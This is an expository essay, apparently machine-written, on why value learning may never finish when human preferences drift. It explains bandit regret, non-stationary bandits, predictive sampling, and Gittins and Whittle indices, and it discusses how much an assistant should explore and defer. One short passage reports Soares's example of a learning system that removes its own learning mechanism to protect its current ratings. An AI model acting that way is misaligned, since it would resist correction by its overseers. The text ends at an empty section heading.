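# Why value learning may never finish when human preferences keep changing

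## Learning what people want when the target is assumed fixed

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, answers or corrections, and then act on it. Researchers turned to it because nobody can write rules covering everything people care about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to recognising cats in video. Programmers can't define a cat by hand, but a system can learn to recognise one from labelled pictures. A value learner would similarly learn from outcomes labelled good or bad. No set of examples covers everything that matters, so Soares wants the learner to notice the gaps and ask its operators about them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences,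 which the robot doesn't know at first, so good play includes the robot actively learning and the human actively teaching.

Most of this work assumes that preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, observe that established methods usually treat what people want as a fixed objective. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that applications often do the same, relying on preferences collected in a single session. With a fixed target, a system can finish learning before it acts and never has to learn again, but if people's preferences change, it is much less clear when it can stop learning.

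Suppose an assistant drafts replies to a user's e-mail and can make each draft either brief or detailed. It succeeds if the user sends the draft unchanged and fails if the user rewrites it. The assistant never observes the user's preference directly, and it never learns how the other draft would have fared.

### Bandits, regret and the case for committing

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The chooser repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which an algorithm has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the option. The target is fixed because each option's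 distribution stays the same in every round.

The algorithm has to divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best so far. Regret measures how well it manages. It is the reward lost compared with always choosing the option that is best at that moment. When the averages never change, one option is best throughout, and the formula is

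R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(a_t) that of the option chosen in round t. Suppose the user accepts brief drafts with probability 0.7 and detailed ones with probability 0.4. Every detailed draft then adds 0.3 to the regret.

The simplest schedule is explore-then-commit:

1. Try every option a set number of times, N.
2. Work out the average reward of each.
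3. Choose the option with the highest average in all remaining rounds.

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that shows two website layouts to equal numbers of visitors, then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month. According to *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), such schedules are also common in clinical trials, crowdsourcing and marketing.

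If N is too small, the algorithm may commit to the wrong option for the rest of the run, but a larger N can waste rounds on an option it could already have dropped. Slivkins shows that the error in an average shrinks roughly as the square root of (log T)/N. For two options, this limits the regret to about N for the testing plus T times that error for the rest. The two parts balance when N is about T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3). A longer run therefore needs more tries, but they take up a smaller share of the rounds. Ignoring the logarithm, that share falls to a tenth when the run is a thousand times as long.

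Exploration can dwindle like this because old evidence stays valid. If the user's taste is the same in December as in January, a draft rejected in January still counts in full, and each new observation makes the average more exact. Other algorithms rely on this too. In each round, epsilon-greedy explores with a probability that falls over time. In the version Slivkins analyses, the probability in round t is proportional to t^(−1/3), again leaving the logarithm aside, so it drops by a factor of ten between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Another algorithm alternates between two options until their ranges of plausible averages no longer overlap, then permanently drops the worse one.

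Committing to one option increases regret even in a world that never changes, because the algorithm cannot go back if later results disappoint. Garivier and colleagues calculated the difference for two options with normally distributed rewards, where the gap Δ between their means is unknown beforehand. When the number of rounds T is large, the best possible explore-then-commit strategy has a regret of about 4 log(T)/Δ, while strategies that stay free to switch can achieve 2 log(T)/Δ. These flexible strategies also explore less and less, and their total regret grows only with log(T), so their regret per round approaches zero. An algorithm that never stops exploring may do so at a rate that approaches zero, which is normal with fixed rewards, or it may have to spend a constant share of its rounds exploring.

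An assistant often sees only what a person chooses, not the rewards that a standard bandit algorithm would observe. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. In each round a person proposes an option, a robot decides which option to carry out, and only the person experiences the reward. If the person already knows their own taste and proposes the best option more often than any other, the robot can carry out the most frequent proposal. Its expected total regret then stays bounded however long the game lasts, so value learning does finish when a person's preferences are fixed and the person knows them.

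The same rule can fail when the person is still finding out what they like. Chan and colleagues pair it with a person who always proposes whatever has done best so far. After a few unlucky early results, the person and robot may settle on the inferior option and never try the other one again. Chan and colleagues' remedy is a robot that never stops trying every option, but does so at a rate that falls toward zero. This works, provided the person proposes the option with the best record more often than any other, because the rewards stay fixed while the person learns about them.

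### Deference on the same schedule

An agent can also learn by deferring to the person, which means leaving a decision to them or letting them overrule or stop the agent. The e-mail assistant defers when it leaves a reply for the user to write or holds a draft until the user approves it.

Chan and colleagues tested a variant of their game in which the robot must either act or let the person act. When the person was still learning, the resulting policy had three stages. The robot first tried options so that the person could experience them, then watched what the person chose, and finally acted alone on its estimate of the best option. It deferred to gather information and stopped once it had enough. Deference also depends on the machine's uncertainty in the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person turn it off.

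Two quantities help compare such schedules. The exploration budget is the share of actions or questions an agent uses to learn rather than to serve its current best estimate. The deference budget is the share of decisions it leaves to the person even though it could act alone. The two overlap, but an agent can use one without the other. An assistant that sends a detailed draft as a test is exploring without deferring. If it leaves a reply to the user, it defers but may learn nothing it could not have predicted.

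A learning system will not necessarily preserve its ability to learn. Soares describes a system that rates some bad outcome highly and predicts that more training data would lower the rating. According to its current ratings, the best action may be to remove its own learning mechanism.

### What a swap costs

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 messages, about a year's worth at 27 a day. It first tries brief and detailed drafts 100 times each. Each detailed draft yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than a brief one, so the assistant loses about 30 successes during testing. The chance that the worse option would come out ahead in this test is far below one in a thousand, and the assistant commits to brief drafts. If nothing changes, its total regret is about 30.

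If the two options swap after round 5,000, perhaps because the user has moved to a job where clients expect full explanations, detailed drafts succeed with probability 0.7 and brief ones with 0.4. But the assistant keeps writing brief ones, so it loses 0.3 in each of the remaining 5,000 rounds. That adds 1,500 and brings its total loss to about 1,530.

A second assistant repeats the whole test at the start of every 1,000 rounds. Each test adds about 30 to its regret, so ten tests add about 300. The sixth test begins just after the swap, and the assistant finds the new favourite right away, so its total regret is about 300 whether or not the user's favourite changes.

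| Schedule | Options swap after round 5,000 | Options never swap |
|---|---|---|
| Test once, then commit | about 1,530 | about 30 |
| Test again every 1,000 rounds | about 300 | about 300 |

The second assistant loses 270 more than the first in a year when nothing happens and 1,230 less in a year when the swap comes. On these figures, its approach is better on average if the chance of such a swap is above 18 per cent. The exploration budget rises from 2 per cent of rounds to 20 per cent, although half of the test drafts go to the better option and lose nothing.

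The example favours repeated testing because the swap happens exactly when a new test begins. If the swap had come after round 5,200, just after a test, the assistant would have served the old favourite for another 800 rounds and lost about 240 more successes. The example is also unfair to committing, because an assistant that only watched its own success rate would notice brief drafts falling from 0.7 to 0.4 and could wait until then to start a new test. Regular testing is essential when the favourite stays as good as before but the neglected option overtakes it. If detailed drafts rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while brief ones stayed at 0.7, the change would not show in the results of the brief drafts.

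Current assistants do act on outdated preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) gave 25 language models six months of simulated conversation with a user whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. The user mentioned the event but did not state the new preference. The models then answered five-way multiple-choice questions about what the user now wanted. Every model chose the old preference more often than it would have if its errors were evenly spread, though the average excess was small (29.2 per cent of wrong answers, against an expected 25 per cent). The questions were also hard by design, and the best model answered 52.8 per cent correctly. A follow-up with two newer models on 200 questions is more telling. Reading only the relevant conversations did not help them, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by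 22 and 11 points. The models lacked information that the user could have supplied if asked.

### Five things that can look like drift

Preparing for changes in preferences is worthwhile only if those changes happen and last. Preference drift is a change over time in what a person or population wants, as opposed to noise in how they report it. If brief drafts become less successful, there may be five different explanations, not all of which are drift.

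The most common reason answers vary is noise. A user who accepts 70 per cent of brief drafts rejects the other 30 per cent without having changed their mind. In a batch of 100, anything from 61 to 79 acceptances is normal. An assistant that reacted to each bad batch would keep abandoning the right option, so it should average over more cases.

A passing mood or context does change what a user wants, but only temporarily. For example, the user may be in a hurry this week, or may want every point covered because they are writing to a lawyer. The assistant should learn which circumstances go with which preference and leave its long-run estimate unchanged.

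Distinguishing lasting change in a person from noise and moods takes at least three measurements. If changes persist, answers from neighbouring dates should resemble each other more than answers from distant ones. If people only fluctuate around a stable baseline, the spacing should make no difference. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied this test to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asked the same adults the same questions three times, about two years apart. They compared statistical models on 536 combinations of a question and a group of respondents. A stable baseline fitted better in 71 per cent of them and lasting change in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The test was biased towards finding lasting change, since a small minority of changing respondents could be enough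 to produce that result. However, the method does not show how many people changed, and four years is a short period to study.

Everyday preferences may be less settled than attitudes. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after experiences they had planned. In 17.5 per cent of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The second rating came only two weeks after the first, so some of these shifts may be noise or moods. If a change lasts, the old evidence is misleading and the assistant has to explore again.

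A population's opinions can change even if nobody changes their mind, because younger generations replace older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question, they estimated how much of the explained variation in answers could be accounted for by year of birth alone, and how much required opinions to shift within birth cohorts. Replacement played a larger part on subjects that people find hard to discuss. Attitudes to homosexuality are a known exception, since many adults did change their minds. Replacement matters for a model trained on the ratings of a whole population, though not for an assistant with one user. The model's developers would have to ask new people, because questioning the original raters again would not reveal the change.

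The last possibility is that the AI system caused the change. The user may come to like brief replies after a year of reading brief drafts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfying expressed preferences is then no proof of success, because a system that shapes what people want can score as well as one that respects it. The system's influence can also slow changes in what people want. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. When circumstances change steadily, the user's values lag behind them by an amount proportional to 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its average. With a pull of 0.8 and an updating speed of 0.1, the lag is nine times what it would be without the pull. The model assumes the pull and does not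 measure it, but Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, including one where short dialogues weakened conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. Asking users about their preferences more often is a doubtful remedy here, since the assistant also influences their answers.

If preferences are fixed, exploration and deference may both shrink towards zero. If preferences drift, the e-mail example suggests a minimum for each, which should depend on how fast people change, how burdensome each check is and how much is lost by acting on an outdated wish. Bandit theory makes the rate of change precise with a variation budget, a cap on the total change in the options' average rewards. Must some exploration and some deference be permanent, and if so, how much of each?

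## Bandits whose rewards change by a limited amount

How much exploration a changing target demands depends on how far it moves in total and on whether the movement ever dies down. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out the relation for a broad class of problems. Their model keeps the K options, the T rounds and the rewards between 0 and 1, but lets each option's average reward move from one round to the next. The only limit is on the total movement. For every step between rounds, take the option whose average moves furthest and note the size of that move. Added up over the whole run, these sizes may not exceed the variation budget V:

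Σ max |μ_(t+1)(a) − μ_t(a)| ≤ V,

where the maximum runs over the options a and the sum over the rounds t from 1 to T − 1.

In the e-mail example, the swap changed both success rates by 0.3 in a single step, so it used 0.3 of the budget. A gradual change of 0.00006 per message over 5,000 messages would use the same amount. The model allows jumps, gradual changes, and bursts of change followed by calm. It assumes that the algorithm's choices don't affect these changes, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose drafts shape the user's taste.

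Besbes and colleagues measure regret against an oracle that knows the best option in every round. Much of the earlier work on changing rewards used a weaker standard, the best single option over the whole run. With a swap halfway through 10,000 messages, a single style of draft gets 5,500 successes and the oracle gets 7,000, so an assistant could match the best fixed style and still fall 1,500 short of the oracle. An algorithm's regret is its loss relative to the oracle under the worst pattern of change that the budget permits.

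### Why the loss grows at least as fast as T^(2/3)

For any algorithm, and any V between 1/K and T/K, Besbes and colleagues proved that this regret is at least of the order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

When averages never change, the corresponding order is √(KT), or only log(T) if a fixed gap separates the best option from the rest. With two options, a budget of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the formula for changing rewards gives about 585, while √(KT) gives about 141. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how losses scale but don't predict their size.

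The proof constructs an environment in which every algorithm does badly:

1. Divide the run into batches of Δ rounds each.
2. At the start of each batch, pick one option at random. Give it an average reward of 1/2 + ε and give all the others 1/2.
3. Make each pick independently of the earlier ones.

Each batch is an ordinary bandit with a fixed target, but the gap ε is set too small to find before the batch ends. Telling apart two success rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. If ε is about √(K/Δ), the algorithm will choose wrong options for a sizeable share of the batch, losing ε each time, or about √(KΔ) per batch. What it learns does not help in the next batch, because the new best option is picked independently of the old one. Over T/Δ batches, the loss adds up to about T · √(K/Δ).

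Shorter batches therefore increase the total loss, but they also use more of the variation budget, since each change of favourite uses ε and there can be up to T/Δ changes. The budget runs out when Δ is about K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this length into the total loss gives the bound.

In the numerical case, each batch lasts about 585 rounds and the better option leads by only 0.058. If an algorithm alternated between the two options for half a batch, it would have about 146 results from each, and chance alone would still put the wrong one ahead about one time in six. By the time it could be fairly confident, the batch would be almost over. (Picking at random throughout would lose about 292 in this environment, which shows how much the missing constant matters.)

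The exponent 2/3 also appeared for explore-then-commit with fixed rewards. In that case it came from a weakness in the schedule, and more flexible algorithms avoid it, but no algorithm can avoid it when rewards change.

This is a worst case, in which preferences change by exactly the amount an assistant will just fail to notice. Nobody's preferences change that way. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies more gradual change. Ruling out sudden jumps in rewards doesn't change the order of the regret. If the speed of change can't jump either, as with gradual seasonal shifts, the order falls from T^(2/3) to T^(3/5), where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a fall from about 464 to about 251, leaving out constants and the number of options. However, the model stretches a fixed curve over the whole run, so rewards change more slowly in a longer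 run and the total change stays bounded. The lower order doesn't apply when change continues at the same speed.

### Restarting, and how much to remember

Besbes and colleagues also found a policy, Rexp3, that nearly achieves the bound. It restarts an older algorithm, Exp3, at regular intervals. Exp3 starts by giving every option the same weight. In most rounds it picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights, and in a small share of rounds, γ, it picks among all the options with equal probability. A reward raises the weight of the option that earned it. The increase is larger if the option was unlikely to be picked, which makes up for how rarely such options are picked. After each batch of rounds, Rexp3 makes all the weights equal again.

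For two options, a budget of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the recommended batch is about 518 rounds long and the exploration rate γ is about 4 per cent. The guaranteed regret exceeds the lower bound only by a constant factor and a small factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Rexp3 explores at the same rate throughout a run, because the change could come at any time. With a fixed budget, that rate is lower for longer runs.

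Throwing away evidence may seem wasteful when evidence is scarce. Besbes and colleagues describe the choice as one between remembering and forgetting. An average over many past rewards has little random error but may describe a preference that no longer exists, while an average over a few recent ones is up to date but unreliable. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, derived a bound that separates the two losses. For a policy that restarts every τ rounds, it is roughly

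τV + T · √(K/τ),

again without constants. The first part comes from outdated evidence and the second from having to relearn. In the numerical case, restarting every 100 rounds gives 100 for outdated evidence and 1,414 for relearning. Restarting every 5,000 rounds gives 5,000 and 200. The two are equal, at 585 each, when τ is 585, which is also the length of the batches in the lower-bound proof.

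Instead of restarting, an algorithm can discount or discard old observations gradually. A sliding window keeps only the most recent observations, while discounting keeps them all but gives older ones less and less weight. Wei and Srivastava point out that regret builds up quickly after each restart because the algorithm has discarded all its observations. Even so, they proved that restarting and a sliding window both achieve regret of the best possible order, and that discounting comes close. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, a shorter version of their work, add that Exp3.S, a relative of Exp3, also comes close without restarting if it explores at a rate of about (KV/T)^(1/3).

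Simulations support the theory, though less closely when the limit on total change, V, grows with the number of rounds, T. Besbes and colleagues ran Rexp3 on two options whose success rates rose and fell in opposite waves, with V = 3 and T between 3,000 and 40,000. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When they let V grow with the square root of T, regret grew as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83.

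### Change that dies down and change that continues

Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per round, which is of the order (KV/T)^(1/3). As T increases, this shrinks towards zero if V stays constant or grows more slowly than T. But if the averages can move by a constant amount v in every round, then V = vT and the loss per round is of the order (Kv)^(1/3), however long the algorithm runs. The best batch length, K^(1/3) · v^(−2/3), doesn't depend on T either. For two options and a change of 0.001 per round, it is about 126 rounds.

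| Rounds | Batch length, total change at most 1 | Loss per round | Batch length, change of 0.001 a round | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 585 | 0.058 | about 126 | 0.126 |
| 1,000,000 | about 12,600 | 0.013 | about 126 | 0.126 |
| 100,000,000 | about 271,000 | 0.003 | about 126 | 0.126 |

The losses in the table are orders of magnitude without constants, but the pattern does not depend on the constants. If the total amount of change is fixed, the algorithm can use its evidence for longer and longer stretches, but if change continues, it is no better informed after ten years than after ten weeks. It also has to keep exploring: when change runs at 0.001 a round, the recommended exploration rate for Exp3.S is about 13 per cent of rounds, however long the run.

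For an assistant handling 27 messages a day, 126 messages is less than five days. That reflects very fast drift, since a success rate could fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in eleven days. If the rates instead move by 0.1 in a year of 10,000 messages, and keep doing so for many years, the best batch length is about 2,700 messages, or 100 days, and the loss per round is on the order of 0.027. The drift is a hundred times slower, but the loss is less than five times smaller because it scales with the cube root of the drift, so in the worst case even slow drift causes substantial losses if it never ends.

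Drift is less harmful when it is random. *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (Slivkins and Upfal, 2008) studies options whose average rewards take a random step up or down in every round and bounce back when they reach 0 or 1. The averages follow Brownian motion observed at regular intervals, and the problem is a special case of Whittle's restless bandits, whose options change whether or not anyone chooses them. The volatility, σ, is the typical size of a step. Because the steps never stop, the total change grows in proportion to T.

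Slivkins and Upfal proved that the long-run loss per round can't vanish. With k options, the chance that the two best are within about σ of each other is of the order kσ. When they are that close, the next step may put either of them ahead by about σ, and no algorithm can predict which. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives at least kσ² per round, even if the player learns the exact current average of every option it tries. If the player sees only the rewards, Slivkins and Upfal's algorithm keeps the loss down to about kσ, apart from logarithmic factors. For two options and σ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 0.0002 and the upper bound is about 0.02. They left this gap open, but even the upper bound falls roughly in proportion to σ, whereas the worst-case bound falls only with the cube root of the rate of change.

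Their algorithm for the better-informed player also shows how to direct permanent exploration. An option that nobody has tried for n rounds has probably moved by about σ√n, so it is worth trying again only once a move of that size could close the gap to the leader. If σ = 0.01, and ignoring a logarithmic safety margin, an option last seen 0.3 behind can wait about 900 rounds, while one last seen 0.05 behind should be tried again after 25. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every option must be tried again within about 1/σ² rounds, or 10,000 in this case.

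### Monitoring costs without noise

So far, exploration has served both to reduce random error and to discover change. Better feedback would help reduce random error. If a user scored every draft exactly, one try would show how good a style is at that moment. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separated the reward lost to each purpose and found that discovering change still requires giving up substantial reward when observations contain no noise. An option that nobody is trying can still improve unnoticed, as detailed drafts could in the e-mail example.

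With K options, T rounds, noise-free rewards and a variation budget V of at least 1, the lowest achievable regret is of the order √(KVT), as long as this is less than T. For two options, a budget of 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 141, compared with 585 when rewards are noisy. If rewards keep changing by 0.001 per round, the loss per round is about 0.045 instead of 0.126, but it still doesn't shrink with time.

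Zhang's policy for this case first tries every option once and drops any that is too far behind to become the best within the variation budget. It then checks the remaining options at regular intervals and keeps choosing the best one between checks. At a change of 0.001 per round, it checks two options about every 32 rounds. Permanently dropping an option is safe only because the policy is given the variation budget, which an assistant would not have for its user.

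An algorithm also loses reward because it doesn't know whether or when the options will change. Suppose the favourite always gives a reward of 0.5 and its rival gives 0.25, but the rival may jump to 0.75 at an unknown moment. Over 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that never tries the rival loses nothing if there is no jump and about 2,500 if the jump comes at the start. An algorithm that tries the rival in a random 1 per cent of rounds loses 25 if there is no jump and detects a jump after about 100 rounds on average, so its total loss is at most about 50. Trying the rival in 0.2 per cent of rounds reduces the loss without a jump to 5, but detection then takes about 500 rounds and the loss after an early jump rises to about 125.

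Zhang proved that no policy for problems of this kind can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. In particular, no policy can keep its loss close to logarithmic when rewards stay fixed and also hold it to about √T when they change. The assistant that retested its drafts every 1,000 messages faced the same trade-off when it gave up 270 successes in a year when nothing changed.

Automatic change detection doesn't remove the need to keep exploring. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a detector that triggers restarts, and the method needs no advance knowledge of how much will change. It still includes a schedule of forced exploration, because the detector can't detect a change in an option that nobody tries. Experiments showed that learning which options to check can work better than checking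 them all in rotation.

### Changes that an algorithm can ignore

The variation budget arguably counts changes that it shouldn't. If a user becomes harder to please and the success rates of both kinds of draft fall by 0.3, this uses up 0.3 of the budget even though the assistant has no reason to change what it does. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents an algorithm called ArmSwitch whose regret depends instead on S, the number of times the best option changes. With K options and T rounds, the regret is of the order √(KST), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two options and one change of the best option in 10,000 rounds, this is about 141, however much the rewards themselves change.

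Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, ignore even some changes of favourite. They call an option safe while the loss from sticking with it stays below √(Kn) over every stretch of n rounds. With two options, an option that trails by 0.3 stops being safe after about 23 rounds, but one that trails by 0.05 stays safe for about 800. If the old favourite recovers before then, switching would have gained little. They count a "significant shift" only when no safe option is left. Their algorithm, META, achieves regret of order √(KT) times the square root of the number of periods between such shifts, again apart from logarithms. It also never does worse than the T^(2/3) order for the variation budget, and it works without being given that budget.

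This is a strong argument against exploring at a constant rate just because people change. META still retries discarded options, since that is the only way to detect whether they have improved. But its chance of starting such a check in a given round is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since its last restart, so after four times as long it checks half as often. Exploration can therefore taper off while the choice stays right, and it returns to its full rate after a restart. If significant shifts keep arriving at a constant rate, exploration never tapers far and the guaranteed limit on loss per round stops shrinking, as it does when the variation budget grows in proportion to T.

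Reacting quickly can also be a mistake. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) gives an example in which one option is better on average but falls behind for half of every cycle. An algorithm that uses less than half a cycle of recent results has a substantial chance of adopting the option that is worse over the whole cycle, while one that averages over at least a full cycle never does. However, the oracle that Besbes and colleagues use would switch options twice per cycle. For a user who wants brief replies on busy days, averaging over a long period avoids needless changes of style but misses what the user wants on the day.

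When rewards change in a regular pattern, learning the pattern is better than discarding old rewards. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) adjusts old rewards to what they would be now. If an option has been declining steadily, the method estimates the slope and corrects for it. If conditions recur, it reuses evidence from the same phase of earlier cycles. It weights each corrected observation by how reliable the correction is. In five controlled cases and a partly simulated investment problem, the method did better than discounting, sliding windows and periodic restarts, especially when patterns recurred. The lower bound still holds, because the environment in its proof has no pattern to learn.

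### When information goes stale too soon

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that change can be a reason to explore less, though it normally looks like a reason to explore more. They argue that how much to explore should depend on how long a piece of information stays useful.

In their example, a player tosses one of two coins each round and earns a dollar for each heads. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability, but after every round there is a 99 per cent chance that someone replaces it with a new coin, which is again equally likely to be either type. One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but that coin has almost always been replaced by the next round. The best plan is therefore to toss the first coin forever and earn an average of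 99 cents a round.

Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit algorithm, does much worse. In each round it draws a plausible average for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. For the second coin, nearly half the draws are 1, which beats 0.99, so the algorithm keeps tossing that coin and earns at most 75 cents a round. Liu and colleagues note that versions designed for changing rewards, with sliding windows, discounting or change detection, also keep giving up reward to learn about that coin.

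Predictive sampling, an alternative to Thompson sampling, draws a plausible sequence of future rewards and calculates what the present average would be if that future came true. When an option hardly changes, its future rewards reveal a lot about its present average, so the estimates vary widely from draw to draw and the algorithm is more likely to explore. Future rewards reveal little about an option that changes all the time, so the estimates for the second coin stay between 0.245 and 0.755. Because these are always below 0.99, predictive sampling never tosses that coin. If nothing changes, the algorithm behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

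Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how often the coin is replaced. Suppose the player tosses the second coin until it shows tails. Compared with the first coin, each heads gains one cent and the final tails loses 99 cents. Let q be the chance of a replacement in each round. Half the replacements for a good coin are also good, so a good coin leads to an average of 2/q heads, and the coin is good at the start half the time. The expected gain is therefore 1/q cents, which exceeds the 99-cent loss only if q is below about 0.01. If nobody ever replaces the coin, the player learns from one toss whether it is good. If replacements happen less than about once in a hundred rounds, it is worth checking the coin forever, and if they are more frequent it is not worth checking at all.

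The lower bound for continuing change is compatible with this, because showing that some loss is unavoidable does not imply that exploring always reduces it. Predictive sampling needs a model of how quickly each option changes. In the coin example, the player knows the replacement rate exactly, but an assistant would have to estimate how quickly preferences change from the same sparse feedback it uses to learn them.

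If a user's preferred length varied unpredictably from one message to the next, a test draft would not show what length they want next, so the assistant should stop testing and set its exploration budget to zero. Its deference budget could remain large, because it could still let the user choose, and the user knows what they want this time.

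## Restless bandits, whose options change while nobody is looking

A variation budget limits how much rewards can change, but an agent may know more than that. Restless bandits model an agent that knows how often preferences change and what they change to. It can use this to work out how far to trust its last observation and when to look again. But even an agent that knows everything about how preferences change may still have to keep asking what they are now.

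### Options that wait

Restless bandits grew out of a problem in which options change only when the agent chooses them. Each option is a project with a state, such as how far a job has progressed or how much the agent knows about it. In each period the agent picks one project and receives a reward that depends on its state. That project's state then changes at random, with probabilities the agent knows, while the other projects' states stay the same. Each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by β, a number between 0 and 1.

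The agent could in principle compare every possible plan, but 20 projects with ten states each have 10^20 combined states. Gittins and Jones found a way around this in the early 1970s, as Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, recounts. They gave each project an index that depends on that project alone, and proved that always choosing the project with the highest index is optimal. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, explains the index by comparing the project with a rival that pays a fixed amount every period. The Gittins index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between the two. For a project in state x, it equals

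G(x) = max over τ of E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) · r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)],

where r_t is the reward t periods from now, E stands for the expected value, and τ is the moment when the agent stops, which it can choose in light of what has happened so far. The index is the best rate of reward that the project can offer before the agent moves on. Suppose one job pays 9 after five days of work and another pays 6 after two. With very little discounting, their indices are about 1.8 and 3 a day, so the agent should do the smaller job first.

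The same rule covers exploration if a project's state is defined as what the agent knows about it. Suppose the e-mail assistant has never tried a format that the user will either always accept or always reject, with equal probability. One try will show which. The format's expected success rate is 0.5, but if β is 0.9, its index is about 0.91, because the assistant can drop the format after a failure and keep it for good after a success. The assistant should therefore try the format unless its current one succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time.

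Exploration can end in this model because a project's index stays the same while the project is not in use. While the assistant uses one format, the others don't change and it learns nothing about them. It therefore has reason to retry a rejected format only if the current format's index falls below the rejected one's.

### Options that do not wait

In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unchosen projects don't change. In his model, the agent attends to M of N projects in each period, but all N keep changing. Each project changes independently of the others, with probabilities that the agent knows and that may depend on whether it attends to the project.

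Gittins's rule fails here because its indices don't depend on what happens to a project while the agent leaves it alone. Suppose β is 0.9 and two jobs take a day each, one paying 10 and the other 11. If both can wait, starting with the job paying 11 is worth 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, and the opposite order is worth 19.9. But if the job paying 10 expires tonight, starting with the job paying 11 is worth only 11, while the opposite order is still worth 19.9. The Gittins indices are 10 and 11 in both cases, so the rule picks the job paying 11 first even when the other is about to expire.

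No simple rule is likely to be optimal for all such problems. According to Niño-Mora, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, even if the projects change completely predictably. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A fast method for restless bandits would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, which includes the better-known class NP. So even an agent with a perfect model of how people change would usually have to settle for an approximate schedule.

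Whittle's approximation starts by relaxing the limit on attention. The agent no longer has to attend to exactly M projects in every period, only to M on average. Whittle then introduced a subsidy λ, which the agent receives for each project it leaves alone. This splits the large problem into N small ones. For each project, the agent maximises the long-run average of

r + λ · (1 − a),

where r is the project's reward and a is 1 if the agent attends to it and 0 if not. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which attending to the project and leaving it alone are equally good. A high index means that only a large payment would justify neglecting the project. With the real limit back in place, the agent attends to the M projects with the highest indices. If neglected projects stay frozen, the Whittle index is the same as the Gittins index.

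The definition makes sense only for indexable projects. A project is indexable if, as the subsidy rises, the set of states in which the agent should leave it alone grows from none to all without ever losing a state. This can fail when attending to a project now lets the agent leave it alone for a long time, because a higher subsidy may then make attending now more attractive. Weber calls the general conditions for indexability "somewhat mysterious", and researchers usually have to prove indexability for one type of problem at a time.

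Even for indexable projects, Whittle's rule may not be optimal. The two jobs have Whittle indices of 10 and 11 whether or not one expires, so the rule does the job with index 11 first and loses the expiring one. The indices assume that the agent can always attend to another project by giving up the subsidy for it, but an agent with one free day cannot get a second. This matters less when there are many projects. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) let the number of projects grow while the agent attends to a fixed share of them, and proved that the best possible reward per project approaches that of the relaxed problem. The reward from Whittle's rule approaches the same limit if the projects are indexable and the proportions in each state stabilize. Weber gives an example in which the proportions keep cycling instead, but the rule still earns 9.9993 per project,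 compared with 10 for the relaxed problem.

### A preference with two states

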